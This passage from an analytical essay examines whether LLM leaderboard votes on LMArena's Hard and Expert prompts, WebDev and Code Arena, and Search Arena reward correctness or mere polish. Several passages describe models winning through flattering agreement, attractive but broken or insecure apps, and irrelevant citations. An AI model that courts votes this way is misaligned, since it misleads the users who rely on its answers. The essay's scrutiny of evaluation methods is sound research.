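- Real-world application: the request has a practical use.

A prompt enters the category if it meets at least six of the seven criteria. About 20% of prompts did at launch, and the share had grown to about a third by November 2025. Llama only sorts the prompts, and the ranking still comes from users' votes.

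The prompt "hello" meets none of the criteria, and "what is cake" meets one. A request for the exact amounts in a home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce meets six, as does a long question about whether a home server can send its email through a 4G dongle and everything else through the ordinary connection. At the same time, the three researchers capped the thousand or so most repeated prompts, mostly greetings, at 25 occurrences each, which removed 8.6% of the votes.

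All seven criteria describe the request, and none measures how often models get it wrong. One published example of a hard prompt asks for the integral of exp(−x²) over the whole real line. The answer, √π, is a standard textbook result, and two strong models will almost certainly both get it right. Another example asks for the best temperature in a windowless office at 50% humidity, which has no single right answer. Votes on prompts like these can't reward accuracy much.

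The labels also contain errors. To check a labelling model, Arena compares its labels on a few thousand battles with those of a stronger model. In the published example, the creative writing category, 96.1% of the labels matched. But only two thirds of the prompts that the labeller put in the category belonged there. Creative writing made up well under a tenth of the sample, so a few mistakes among the many other prompts were enough to dilute the category.

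### What makes a prompt "expert"

LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* introduced a narrower label. Another language model, DeepSeek-v3-0324, reads each prompt without the answers and judges whether it "likely reflects expert-style reasoning and framing". About 5.5% of prompts pass. Most of these are also hard by the older test, with 3.8% of all prompts getting both labels. The rest are mostly advanced questions outside technical fields. In one, the user describes a railway incident in which a controller misunderstood a track team's use of the accepted phrase "Clear on Main", and asks what kinds of bias and miscommunication were involved. Prompts labelled hard but not expert include a small date calculation in Python and a question about algae in an aquarium.

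Arena has described the source of its expert prompts inconsistently. Arena's December 2025 comparison, *Studying the Frontier*, described the category as holding only the hardest prompts "from expert users". On a help page updated in March 2026, Arena (2026) attributed the prompts to "expert contributors". Both descriptions are wrong, or at least misleading. The launch post is the only one of the three that explains the procedure, which uses the text of the prompt and no information about the person who typed it. An expert prompt on Arena is therefore one that sounds as if an expert wrote it. LMArena also acknowledged in the launch post that it had not hired human experts, and expected the tags to be "less strict and more noisy" as a result.

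The difficulty of a prompt can be a poor guide to the expertise of the person who wrote it. One of LMArena's examples of an expert prompt includes the request "Explain kakutanis fixed point theorem". The theorem is advanced mathematics, but someone asking for an explanation probably doesn't know it yet and would struggle to notice a gap in the proof.

LMArena launched its occupational categories at the same time. It adapted 23 fields from the US government's classification of occupations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to none, one or several of them. Software accounts for about 28% of prompts, writing and language for 25%, and the sciences for 17%. Eight of the largest fields have their own leaderboards. The labels describe a prompt's subject, so a patient's question about a rash counts towards Medicine and Healthcare just as a dermatologist's does.

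Counting only the votes on one subject doesn't necessarily widen the score gaps between models. On 22 November 2026, the top 15 models spanned 22 points in Arena's (2026) software category and 34 points in its general text ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon led both rankings.

### What the filter did to the rankings

The clearest evidence on whether using only hard prompts stops answers from winning on polish is from August 2024, when LMSYS published its Hard Prompts ranking with and without style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. The table compares those ranks with the general ones. Several models could share a rank.

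| Model | All prompts | Hard Prompts | All prompts, style control | Hard Prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

When LMSYS counted only hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, the small models that had gained most from their style, rose slightly. They fell only under style control, and GPT-4o-mini fell further on hard prompts (seven places) than on all prompts (five). So filtering for difficulty did not have the same effect as style control in 2024. The filter did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that something other than style also counted for more on hard prompts. Style control may penalise useful reasoning, especially on hard prompts, but that would not explain why the two small models did not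 fall under the filter alone.

In May 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts but dropped sharply in the Hard Prompts ranking, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1 moved up. Arena's analysis of Llama 3, published the same month, found that Llama 3 won most often on open-ended tasks such as brainstorming and writing, and least often on closed ones such as mathematics and translation.

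The Expert filter changed the order more. At launch, LMArena published the top 30 and a second ranking that weights the eight largest occupational fields equally. "Thinking" marks a model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Model | Equal weight to eight fields | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 5th | 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2nd | 2nd |
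| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28th | 3rd |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | 4th |
| GPT-5 (high) | 4th | 6th |
| o3 | 3rd | 10th |
| Grok 4 | 21st | 18th |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 6th | 28th |
| ChatGPT-4o Latest | 7th | below 30th |

The first few Expert places are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) led with 1501 points, give or take 26, and its margin of error overlaps or touches those of the next eight models. Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a margin above 30 points in both rankings, so its jump of 25 places may be partly luck. Chance is less likely to explain the falls of GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT-4o. Arena updates the Expert ranking as votes arrive, and its changelog shows it was still adding models, including GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The order has certainly changed since this launch list.

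Arena's December comparison covered the 139 models with general ratings above 1300 as of 1 December 2025. Arena subtracted each model's general rating from its Expert rating, with style control applied to both. The median difference was +15 for the 42 thinking models and −9 for the 97 others. This 24-point gap is modest, since it turns an even match into one that the thinking model wins about 53% of the time.

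Individual models moved much further. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points, GPT-4o lost 29 to 39, depending on the version, and Google's small Gemma models lost 33 to 70. On general prompts, Grok 4.1 was five points ahead of Opus 4.5 (1465 to 1460), which is practically a tie. On expert prompts, Opus was 105 points ahead (1545 to 1440), enough to win about 65% of votes against Grok.

Opus 4.5 gained more without thinking (+85) than with it (about +52), so extended reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Arena had added both versions to its text ranking only five days before the snapshot, so their scores were very new. A 105-point lead is probably too large to be noise, but the difference between the two versions may well be noise. Almost a year later, Opus 4.5 is also ahead in the general ranking, where it is 54th and Grok 4.1 is 69th.

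Arena applied style control to both sets of ratings, so the comparison measures what the Expert filter adds after adjusting for length and formatting. It does not show what the filter would do without that adjustment, and the 2024 ranks give some reason for caution about the filter's effect on its own.

### Why harder prompts might help, and why they might not

To weigh the extra errors that hard prompts should produce against the difficulty of seeing them, suppose as before that the plain model never errs, and let e be the share of prompts on which the polished one does. The polished model's chance of winning a vote is then

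s × (1 − e × c)

The polished model loses extra votes only when it makes a mistake and the voter notices, so the ranking depends on its error rate e multiplied by the chance c that a voter notices an error. With the earlier figures (s = 0.7, e = 0.1, c = 0.2), the polished model leads by 136 points. Suppose a filter for hard prompts raises its error rate to 0.4. If voters still notice one error in five, its lead shrinks to 103 points. If they notice half, because harder prompts bring better-informed voters, it shrinks to 42. If they notice only one in twenty, the lead is 136 points, the same as without the filter.

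The filter looks promising in this example because detection would have to fall by three quarters to cancel the benefit. But this assumes that the error rate quadruples, and neither the Hard nor the Expert label measures errors. Even at e = 0.4, voters would need to catch about 71% of the errors before the more accurate model ranked higher.

Some of the criteria for Hard Prompts make answers easier to check. When a request is specific and has a precise answer, the voter can see whether the answer meets the conditions. Other criteria, such as domain knowledge and complexity, make checking harder. The lettuce grower asked for exact quantities, but would learn whether they were right only after mixing the solution and waiting for the lettuce to grow.

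One of LMArena's expert prompts is harder still. It describes an infinite tree in which every node branches into two and is labeled 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The task is to find, to ten decimal places, the p that gives a 50% chance that some infinite downward path contains at most one 1. The problem reduces to the equation 3p³ − 10p² + 12p − 4 = 0, and p is about 0.5306. Anyone who has the equation can check an answer in seconds. A voter without it may see two confident derivations that end in different decimals, know only that at least one is wrong, and have little to go on except which looks better.

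Some evidence suggests that harder prompts come from people who know more. On SEAL Showdown, where Scale takes users' professions from their résumés, Scale Labs found that professionals in every field asked harder questions than other users. It rated 61.2% of medical professionals' medical prompts and 50.7% of legal professionals' legal prompts as highly difficult. Scale competes with Arena, but this finding would, if anything, favour Arena's approach.

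Even if experts ask hard questions more often than other people do, most hard questions may still come from non-experts. If one in fifty people asking medical questions were a doctor, and a tenth of everyone else's questions were hard, doctors would have written only about 11% of the hard ones. The one in fifty and the tenth are invented for illustration. The difference between experts and others was also smaller for technology questions, and software is the largest field on Arena, both overall and among expert prompts.

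Li and colleagues found that the share of hard prompts in Arena's data rises during the school year, and suggest that students may be entering homework problems. A student who needs help with a problem can't easily tell which of two solutions is correct.

### What the votes on hard prompts can show

LMArena's main argument for the Expert category is that it spreads the models out. With equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 56 on all prompts (the figures for hard and all prompts are averages over 20 random samples). Equal vote counts matter because smaller samples produce wider spreads by chance. At these gaps, the best model would beat the thirtieth in about 62% of votes on expert prompts and 58% on all prompts.

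In the formula above, a voter who stops noticing errors also widens the gap between a polished model and a plain one, so a wider spread alone isn't evidence of better judging. An earlier Arena experiment avoided the weaknesses of human voters by replacing them with GPT-4-Turbo, which compared answers from GPT-4 and Llama-70b on 50 prompts at each hardness score. GPT-4 won more often as the score rose. The judge and the winner were both OpenAI models, but other pairs, such as Claude Sonnet against the smaller Claude Haiku, followed a similar trend. This supports the claim that harder prompts bring out real differences between models, but it can't show that human voters see those differences. The researchers called evaluating models on such prompts "a non-trivial task".

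The direction of the changes is better evidence than the spread. Thinking models, which are probably more accurate on difficult problems, gained ground, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which did well with the general public, lost ground. That pattern would be surprising if voters on expert prompts had been mainly choosing the more pleasing answer.

LMArena also compared its Expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, and found the two "largely consistent". GDPval ranks Claude Opus 4.1 first, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. With the thinking version of Opus 4.1, the Expert ranking has the same order except that Gemini is ahead of GPT-5. LMArena did not know which version of Opus OpenAI had tested, and if it was the one without thinking, three of the ten pairs disagree instead of one. The agreement over GPT-4o is more interesting, because ChatGPT-4o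 was well ahead of Grok 4 when LMArena gave the eight fields equal weight but behind it on expert prompts, as GPT-4o was in GDPval.

GDPval relies on experts' judgements of different tasks, so it can't show whether the winning answer in an Arena battle was correct. To show that, somebody would have to check the answers people voted on for hard prompts against verified ones. Neither Li's accounts of Hard Prompts nor LMArena's and Arena's posts on Arena Expert report such a check. Berkeley students re-judged 160 randomly selected battles for Chiang and colleagues but did not report hard prompts separately. A check would be feasible for some hard prompts, since a program can be run and an integral or the tree problem has one answer.

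Until then, the votes support the claim that hard and expert prompts separate models partly by ability, but they don't establish what happens to the detection rate. The evidence is weakest on style, because in the only direct comparison, from 2024, the polished small models kept their places until LMSYS adjusted for style.

### The same voters, with more to read

The filter selects votes after people have cast them, so it doesn't change how they vote. Arena still doesn't reward voters for being right. Checking an answer about a contract or a proof takes much longer than checking a recipe, for no extra reward, so voters are probably more tempted to skim on the prompts that the filter keeps.

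Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats into battles since March 2026, which brings in more hard and expert prompts. According to Arena, prompts from these chats tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. The users are in the middle of a task and already have some context, which might help them judge, but they came for an answer, not to compare two. They can skip the vote, and Arena leaves skipped battles out, which is useful if the people who skip are the ones who can't tell the answers apart. Votes from users who choose the nicer-looking answer to get on with their work still count.

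Neither label tests for flattery. Another of LMArena's expert examples opens with "All organisms use exactly 3 rRNA species, right?" (rRNA is the RNA in ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins.) The claim is false, since animals, plants and fungi have four in the ribosomes in the main part of the cell. The user clearly knows some biology, and the question invites agreement. In the next message, the user accepts the correction and then offers another generalisation for the model to confirm. A different user might have preferred a model that said yes the first time, and that vote would have counted fully in the Expert ranking.

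The occupational leaderboards are more exposed to pleasing but wrong answers because they include everyone who asks about a subject. GPT-4o lost more points than any other model between the Hard and Expert rankings, yet LMArena named it among the high scorers in Medicine and Healthcare. It may have given good medical answers, or people worried about their health may prefer reassuring ones, and there is no way to tell which from the labels.

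## Web development arenas, where voters use the program

In December 2024 the team behind Arena opened WebDev Arena, where voters try out two small web applications before choosing between them. Voters on the text arena can only read two answers and decide which one to believe.

### One comparison in WebDev Arena

A visitor to WebDev Arena types a request, such as Arena's example "Build a simple chess game". The site sends it to two models, along with instructions that every model receives. The instructions describe the model as an expert engineer and "also a great UI/UX designer", someone who designs how an interface looks and feels to use. They ask for an interactive app in a single file, with consistent colours and even spacing, built with React, a popular toolkit for web pages.

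An arena's standing instructions to the models can override a visitor's. Willison's *WebDev Arena* describes him asking for a tool with "No React" and getting a React app from both models. Because both used React, his vote couldn't penalise either one for it.

Models also had to return their code in a fixed format that listed any extra software packages the app needed. In Arena's tests, models scored between 13 and 89 rating points higher without this requirement, so some ratings partly reflected how well a model handled the format.

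Each app then runs in its own sandbox, a virtual machine that isolates faulty or malicious code. The visitor sees the two apps side by side, plays a few moves in each chess game, and votes for one app, a tie, or "both bad". Voters still see apps with errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, as it does for text.

### What Code Arena changed

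WebDev Arena tested whether a model could write a whole app in one attempt. Its successor, Code Arena, launched in November 2025. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, models in Code Arena plan, create files, run commands, and reread and edit their own work over several rounds of user requests. Code Arena logs every action and saves the session so that people can reopen it.

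The apps also appear on screen while the models are still building them, which lets visitors start testing sooner but may favour fast models. To avoid this, BigCodeArena, a research project with a similar design, shows neither program until both are ready. LMArena records response times with each vote and says it checks how changes to the site affect voting.

LMArena says that it scores each model on whether the app does what it should (functionality), is clear and responsive (usability), and matches the request (fidelity). It also includes "design, taste, and aesthetics" in its description of the vote, and its public leaderboard gives each model a single rating. LMArena does not explain in the post how it combines the separate judgements into one number. Unless a failure of functionality rules an app out, a voter can still choose an app with a broken button because it looks good.

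InfoQ (2025) reported at the launch that LMArena had not "yet" merged the old votes into the new ranking. In its own post, LMArena argued more firmly against a merger because it would mix results from different scoring systems and environments. The new leaderboard therefore started from zero. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) listed 59,038 votes on 29 models on 11 December 2025, and Arena (2026) listed 391,241 votes on 90 models on 19 June 2026, an average of about 1,750 new votes a day.

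### Visible and hidden defects

Visible defects, such as a blank page, a button that does nothing, or chess pieces that won't move, show up as soon as someone uses an app. A confident explanation can't hide them, so their detection rate, c, should be close to 1. Hidden defects don't show up in a short, ordinary trial. Finding them takes a deliberate test, a reading of the code, or time.

How often a defective app wins depends heavily on the share of defects that are visible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a polished app with a defect meets a plain app without one. Voters notice 95% of visible defects and 5% of hidden ones. Those who notice the defect choose the plain app, and the rest choose the polished app 70% of the time. If half of the defects are visible, voters catch 50% of them and the defective app wins 35% of votes. If only one defect in ten is visible, they catch 14% and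 it wins 60%.

As models improve, visible defects will probably disappear from their apps first, especially if developers train the models on votes. Fewer apps would have defects, but those that did would win more often because voters would be less likely to notice them.

Insecure code is the best-documented hidden defect. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) examines "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI model writes the code. It reports that more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly contained weaknesses an attacker could exploit. An app can therefore pass every test a voter would think of and still be unsafe.

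*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports an average of 16.8 security issues per app in scans of 400 AI-generated web apps. Scans of the running apps produced 63% of the findings, but all 699 issues rated high came from static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Voters clicking around an app are unlikely to find these high-rated issues, since an automated scanner attacking the running app found none of them.

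Scanners miss flaws too. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), the most serious real flaw let an attacker forge the token that proves who is logged in, and so take over an account. Only a manual review found it, and the scanners' most severe alert was a false alarm.

These apps did not come from an arena. Many arena apps are small demonstrations without accounts or stored data, so there is little to attack. This is less true of the marketplaces and booking sites that people now request on Code Arena.

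A voter who never reloads the page won't notice that an app loses data. An expense tracker, for example, may accept entries and show them in a neat list, then lose them all when the user reloads.

A clean interface can also hide wrong calculations. One Code Arena user asked for a tool that graphs a function with its first and second derivatives. A smooth curve with the wrong values looks as convincing as the right one, unless the user tries a function whose derivatives they already know. Another user asked for a cryptocurrency tracker filled with sample holdings, so the voter has no real portfolio to compare with the totals.

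Voters who use a mouse and see well are also unlikely to notice poor accessibility, such as buttons that a keyboard can't reach or images without descriptions for a blind user's screen reader. Voters who depend on these features would notice at once, but they probably cast a small share of the votes.

Whether a defect stays hidden depends partly on how long voters spend looking. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 5,557 sessions in which people used programs on its platform, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Some people may have spent longer in total by opening the same program more than once. In the chess example, 30 seconds is enough to find out whether the pieces move. A voter who knows the quickest checkmate, which takes two moves by each side, could also test whether the program detects the end of a game, but most voters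 probably wouldn't think of trying.

### What wins votes

Arena's analysis of WebDev Arena suggests that voters can tell two apps apart more easily than two texts. Ties made up 26% of votes, compared with 35% on the text arena. The 26% appears to include "both bad" votes, which were 18% of the total, so voters called the two apps equally good in only about 8% of votes.

Visible defects explain many of the "both bad" votes. Some models tried to use software libraries that do not exist, and others wrote code that would not compile. Arena identifies Llama 3.1 as the main source of these errors. Voters notice when an app fails to start, but a "both bad" vote doesn't show which app was worse.

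When both apps work, voters may choose one for its function or only for its colour scheme. Many WebDev Arena voters also had little reason to look closely, because they had clicked on a sample prompt on the home page and had no use for the app or requirements to check it against. When Arena removed repeated prompts, cutting the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473, the ranking hardly changed. The sample prompts therefore probably did not distort the ranking, although voters who wrote their own prompts may also have judged largely by appearance.

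A model's ranking can also depend on the kind of app. The largest groups of prompts on WebDev Arena were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and copies of existing products (11.6%). Gemini 2.0 Flash was near the bottom for games and did much better in other categories. A plausible explanation is that players soon notice when a game breaks its rules, while a landing page mostly needs to look good, but Arena did not check whether Gemini's games failed more often.

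In 2026 Arena sorted more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts into seven overlapping categories, each with its own ranking. Requests modelled on a known website or product were the most common, at about 29%, and simulations made up about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning ranked high in every category. GPT-5.5 was especially strong in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark was especially strong in marketing sites, consumer apps and designs based on an existing product.

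Prompts for marketing sites, data tools and consumer apps are also becoming more common, while games and simulations make up a smaller share. This makes the prompts more like the apps people build, but it probably also makes defects harder to see. Data tools and shops can have errors that don't show on screen, and marketing sites give voters little to judge except appearance.

Ideally, a study would compare how people vote on the same programs with and without running them. BigCodeArena comes closest to this, but its ranking uses only the 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code was run. Zhuo and colleagues made the comparison with LLM judges instead, measuring how often each judge agreed with the human vote. Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed more often when they had the program's output as well as its code. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 56.7% to 62.3% overall, and from 55.0%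 to 71.8% on diagrams, where the program's output is a picture.

The judges saw screenshots of the opening screen but did not use the programs. Seeing how a program looked when it started brought their judgments closer to the human votes. This result fits equally well with voters rewarding programs that run and voters rewarding programs that look good.

Zhuo and colleagues also had two experienced programmers rejudge 470 of the comparisons. The programmers ran all the code, did not see the original votes, and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the voters in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%, and they agreed with each other in 83.2%. On the text arena, the Berkeley students had agreed with each other more often than with the voters. That gap is absent here, which is a good sign for letting voters run programs.

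But some of BigCodeArena's votes came from 15 recruited volunteers with programming experience, so its voters were not a typical crowd. The two programmers tested the programs by using them, so they could easily miss a hidden defect too.

One user in the study asked for an event planner and, in the first round, filled in the form to see whether it worked. Once the basic function seemed to work, the user turned to appearance, complaining in the next message that the page was "very boring looking" and asking for more emojis, graphics and colour.

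*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) gives an idea of how much appearance can matter when the apps work. It compared ten tools that turn a written request into a website or app. The 194 invited judges, who had professional experience in design, web development or research, made 4,075 blind comparisons. They had to view each page in full screen and then choose the project they would be more likely to deliver to a client, with no option for a tie.

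Before the judging, Jung and colleagues made sure every page displayed. They allowed each tool two attempts at every prompt, with up to two rounds of repairs per attempt. They deliberately left out loading speed, accessibility and code quality.

The best tool, Orchids, won 67.5% of its comparisons, and the weakest, Replit, won 38.9%. Several of the tools probably run on the same underlying models, and Jung and colleagues attribute the differences to factors such as templates, images and how each tool handles prompts. The winners also had fewer broken controls, so the gap isn't purely visual. But 67.5% is close to the polish advantage of 0.7 in the earlier calculations, even though the voters were professionals.

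### Votes compared with tests

The app people vote for in these arenas may not be the one that works. Automated software benchmarks run tests, some of them faulty, but rarely on apps that people have voted on. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, compared people's votes with whether the apps worked.

The system sends an AI agent to explore each app as a software tester would, for up to 100 steps. It tracks which parts of the code have run, and when the agent stops reaching new parts, another model suggests what to try next. Language models then use recordings of the exploration to score the app's looks, its usability, and how well it meets the request.

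Liu and colleagues applied this to 197 pairs of apps from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. The system and the voters picked the same app in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. They agreed on 73.8% of the 65 pairs with the closest scores and on all but one of the 50 pairs with the widest gaps.

In that one case, the voter chose a polished app that crashed when it tried to perform its main function over a plainer app that worked. Six annotators had already reviewed all the votes and corrected those they considered careless, but they left this one unchanged.

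The 85.3% is less reassuring than it looks because it measures agreement with the system's overall score, not with tests of function. Appearance accounts for about 44% of that score (a third for looks and a ninth for whether the app has the requested visual features), so a voter who cared only about appearance could agree with it fairly often. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the votes matched the usability or function scores alone. The corrections to the votes probably also raised the agreement.

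A model's scores for looks and function can differ widely. The table gives the scores of five of the 17 models, in standard deviations above or below the average for all 17.

| Model | Looks | Usability | Requested functions | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.43 | +1.76 | +1.09 | 1st |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.24 | +0.85 | +0.61 | 2nd |
| Kimi K3 | +0.59 | +1.03 | +1.14 | 4th |
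| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.16 | +0.85 | +1.41 | 6th |
| MiniMax M3 | −0.32 | −1.44 | −2.37 | 17th |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second because its apps look best, although six models delivered more of the requested functions. Claude Opus 4.8 delivered the most and ranks sixth. Claude's result needs some caution because Opus 4.8 was also the judge. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a Google model, 130 of the 136 pairs of models kept their order in the overall ranking. Tencent also has an interest in the results, since one of its models came fifth, and Tencent has not released the data or the code.

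The correlation between looks and usability was 0.85 across models but only 0.36 across individual apps. An app's good looks are therefore weak evidence that it is usable, but a model that usually makes good-looking apps usually makes usable ones too. This helps explain how a ranking built on thousands of votes can be roughly right even when many votes go to the prettier app. It also explains why the ranking is least reliable for a model that is much better at looks than at everything else.

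*ArtifactsBench* (2025), an automated benchmark, produced a ranking 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's. It placed OpenAI's o3-mini slightly higher than the voters did because the model's code was robust, fast and easy to extend. Voters can easily notice the speed but not the other two qualities.

Zhuo and colleagues found that their ranking matched the text arena's ranking for coding prompts (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 means the same order) more closely than it matched BigCodeBench, a benchmark that runs tests on Python code (0.43). Votes from people who ran the programs thus agreed more with other votes than with test results. The rankings have so few models in common that the difference could be chance, and BigCodeBench covers only Python.

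Nobody appears to have published a security test of apps from an arena, so it isn't known how often the less secure app wins. WebCraftBench tested only the part of each app that runs in the browser, which excludes most problems with accounts and stored data.

### From polished prose to polished pages

When voters run the program, a persuasive description can't hide an obvious failure such as a blank page. If a defect stays hidden, polish can still help a wrong answer win, but through visual design instead of wording. If UI-Bench's 67.5% is the more attractive app's share of votes among people who miss its defect, that app wins unless more than about 26% of voters notice the defect and vote against it. Hardly any would notice a fake login or a slightly wrong sum.

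Good design may also make people less suspicious. Jung and colleagues cite a Stanford study in which 46% of comments about whether a website was credible mentioned its look and feel. If this carries over to apps, visual polish lowers the detection rate, as confident wording does in text. Style control for text doesn't correct for this, and LMArena mentions no equivalent for colours, layout or animation in its account of Code Arena.

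Appearance is part of what people want from a website, so arenas shouldn't remove its effect completely. It would be better to have voters do more with the apps. *From Prompt to Product* (2025) reports that people saw little difference between the tools when they rated apps one at a time, but saw clear differences when they compared apps directly after using them for set tasks. An arena could ask voters to save something, reload the page and enter a calculation they know the answer to. That would reveal some hidden defects, though fewer people would probably finish voting.

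Security flaws would still need a separate test. Code Arena already stores the apps with the votes, so Arena could scan the apps and report how often the one with the more serious flaw won. Arena lists execution success and visual quality among its possible future analyses, and these would at least show how often a good-looking app wins without working.

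## Search arenas, where voters see citations

Voters on the text arena who doubt a factual claim have to look it up themselves. In a search arena, answers link to web pages, so voters can open the page cited for a claim and check whether the claim appears there. Arena opened Search Arena on 18 March 2025, as a separate tab on its site, for models that search the web before they answer.

### One comparison in Search Arena

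A visitor types a question, and two anonymous models search the web and answer it side by side. Each answer has clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of references. Voting works as it does on the text arena.

Each company formats its citations differently, which could reveal which model wrote an answer, and the format itself might sway voters. Arena therefore put a random share of the answers into a standard format and left the rest in the company's own. In its first analysis, of about 7,000 votes, Arena found a small advantage of about 8 rating points for the standard format and no significant change in the rankings. With more data, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the format had no significant effect on votes or rankings.

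Links should raise the detection rate, c, if voters open them, because checking a claim then takes a click instead of a search. They also make some errors easier to expose. A model that invents a fact has to attach a page to it, and anyone who opens the page can see the mismatch, as Surge's pharmacologists did with the dopamine answer on Antidote.

### The votes and the regression

Miroyan and colleagues, who include founders of Arena, studied their own platform in a paper published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025 they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The 12 search models came from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity.

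Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a particular fact. The others asked for things like analysis, recommendations or practical instructions. A source can support the facts in those answers but can't show whether the advice is good.

To check that people weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons again. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The Berkeley students who rechecked text arena votes had agreed with the voters in 73% to 83% of cases. The samples are small and the methods differ, but these results show no sign that links make voters agree more often with careful checkers.

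To find out what wins votes, Miroyan and colleagues added terms to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here a and b are the two models' strengths on a scale where one unit equals about 174 rating points. The term z is the amount of some feature, such as citations, in A's answer minus the amount in B's, rescaled so that different features can be compared. The coefficient γ is how strongly that feature is linked to winning.

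### How they labelled the citations

To check whether citations support the claims they are attached to, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 documents for 780 conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into pairs of one claim and its link, compared each claim with the text of the linked page, and labelled the pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no error rate.

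The table shows the main coefficients and the effect each would have in an otherwise even match if one answer were one unit of z ahead. The conversions assume that one unit is one standard deviation, the usual choice.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58% | +58 |
| Length, factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% | +27 |
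| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% | +36 |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% | +50 |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% | +47 |
| Links to technology and coding sites | 0.073 | 52% | +13 |
| Links to forums and blogs | 0.061 | 52% | +11 |
| Links to social media | 0.057 | 51% | +10 |
| Links to Wikipedia and similar sites | −0.071 | 48% | −12 |

Answers with more citations won more often, and irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so there is no evidence that voters penalized answers that their own sources contradicted.

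### What the coefficients can and can't prove

Miroyan and colleagues write in their abstract that voters are "influenced" by the number of citations, but they call their analysis purely correlational. An answer with many citations may come from a model that searched more widely and found better information. Length could also explain part of the result, since a longer answer has room for more claims. When Arena included length and citation count together in an analysis of the first 7,000 votes, both stayed significant, so length does not fully explain the citation effect. The paper reports no such check for irrelevant citations, where it would matter most.

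The irrelevant label also covers a range of faults. Miroyan and colleagues looked at examples and found invented connections and loosely related pages, but also inferences that went slightly beyond the source. A voter who liked an answer containing a reasonable inference wasn't necessarily fooled.

Each coefficient refers to a typical difference between two answers, not to a single citation. If the number of irrelevant citations varies less than the number of supporting ones, one extra irrelevant link counts for more than one extra supporting link. The paper does not report how much each number varies.

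Even so, the two coefficients would probably not be nearly equal if many voters were opening links and marking answers down for bad ones. In that case, irrelevant citations should help an answer much less than supporting ones, or hurt it.

Voters respond to much more than citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place while citing fewer sources than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Arena adjusted its first ranking for the number of citations, several models that had held different ranks became tied.

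### Do voters open the links?

In a post for Arena, King, Miroyan and Wu explain the effect by saying that references make an answer feel grounded and credible "even if users don't click the links". This is an inference from the votes, since they give no click figures and the fields that Miroyan and colleagues list for their public dataset do not include clicks.

Some of the other results fit this explanation. The number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect for requests for practical guidance, such as help with a bug. Users can try a suggested bug fix, but they have no quick way to check an analysis of the strategic consequences of the Cuban Missile Crisis, so they may judge it by its number of sources instead. Analysis may also need more sources than debugging does.

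Voters favoured sites such as Reddit over Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues point out that Wikipedia articles are long and broad, and often out of date for questions about current events. In one of their examples, a voter with a question about sports news rejected an answer that cited Wikipedia for one that cited a news outlet's sports pages. This is a better explanation than that of King and colleagues, who describe the favoured sites as specific and trusted, and Wikipedia as vague or generic, because it is odd to call Reddit more trustworthy than Wikipedia. The source effects are small in any case, and in Arena's first analysis none remained once it accounted for length and citation count.

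*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), a reanalysis of the same data from outside the Arena team, tested whether better news sources win votes. Yang extracted 366,087 citations, of which 9% led to news outlets. He scored the outlets for reliability, using ratings from fact-checkers and similar bodies, and for political leaning. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the voter picked a winner, neither score was significantly linked to the vote after he adjusted for length and number of citations.

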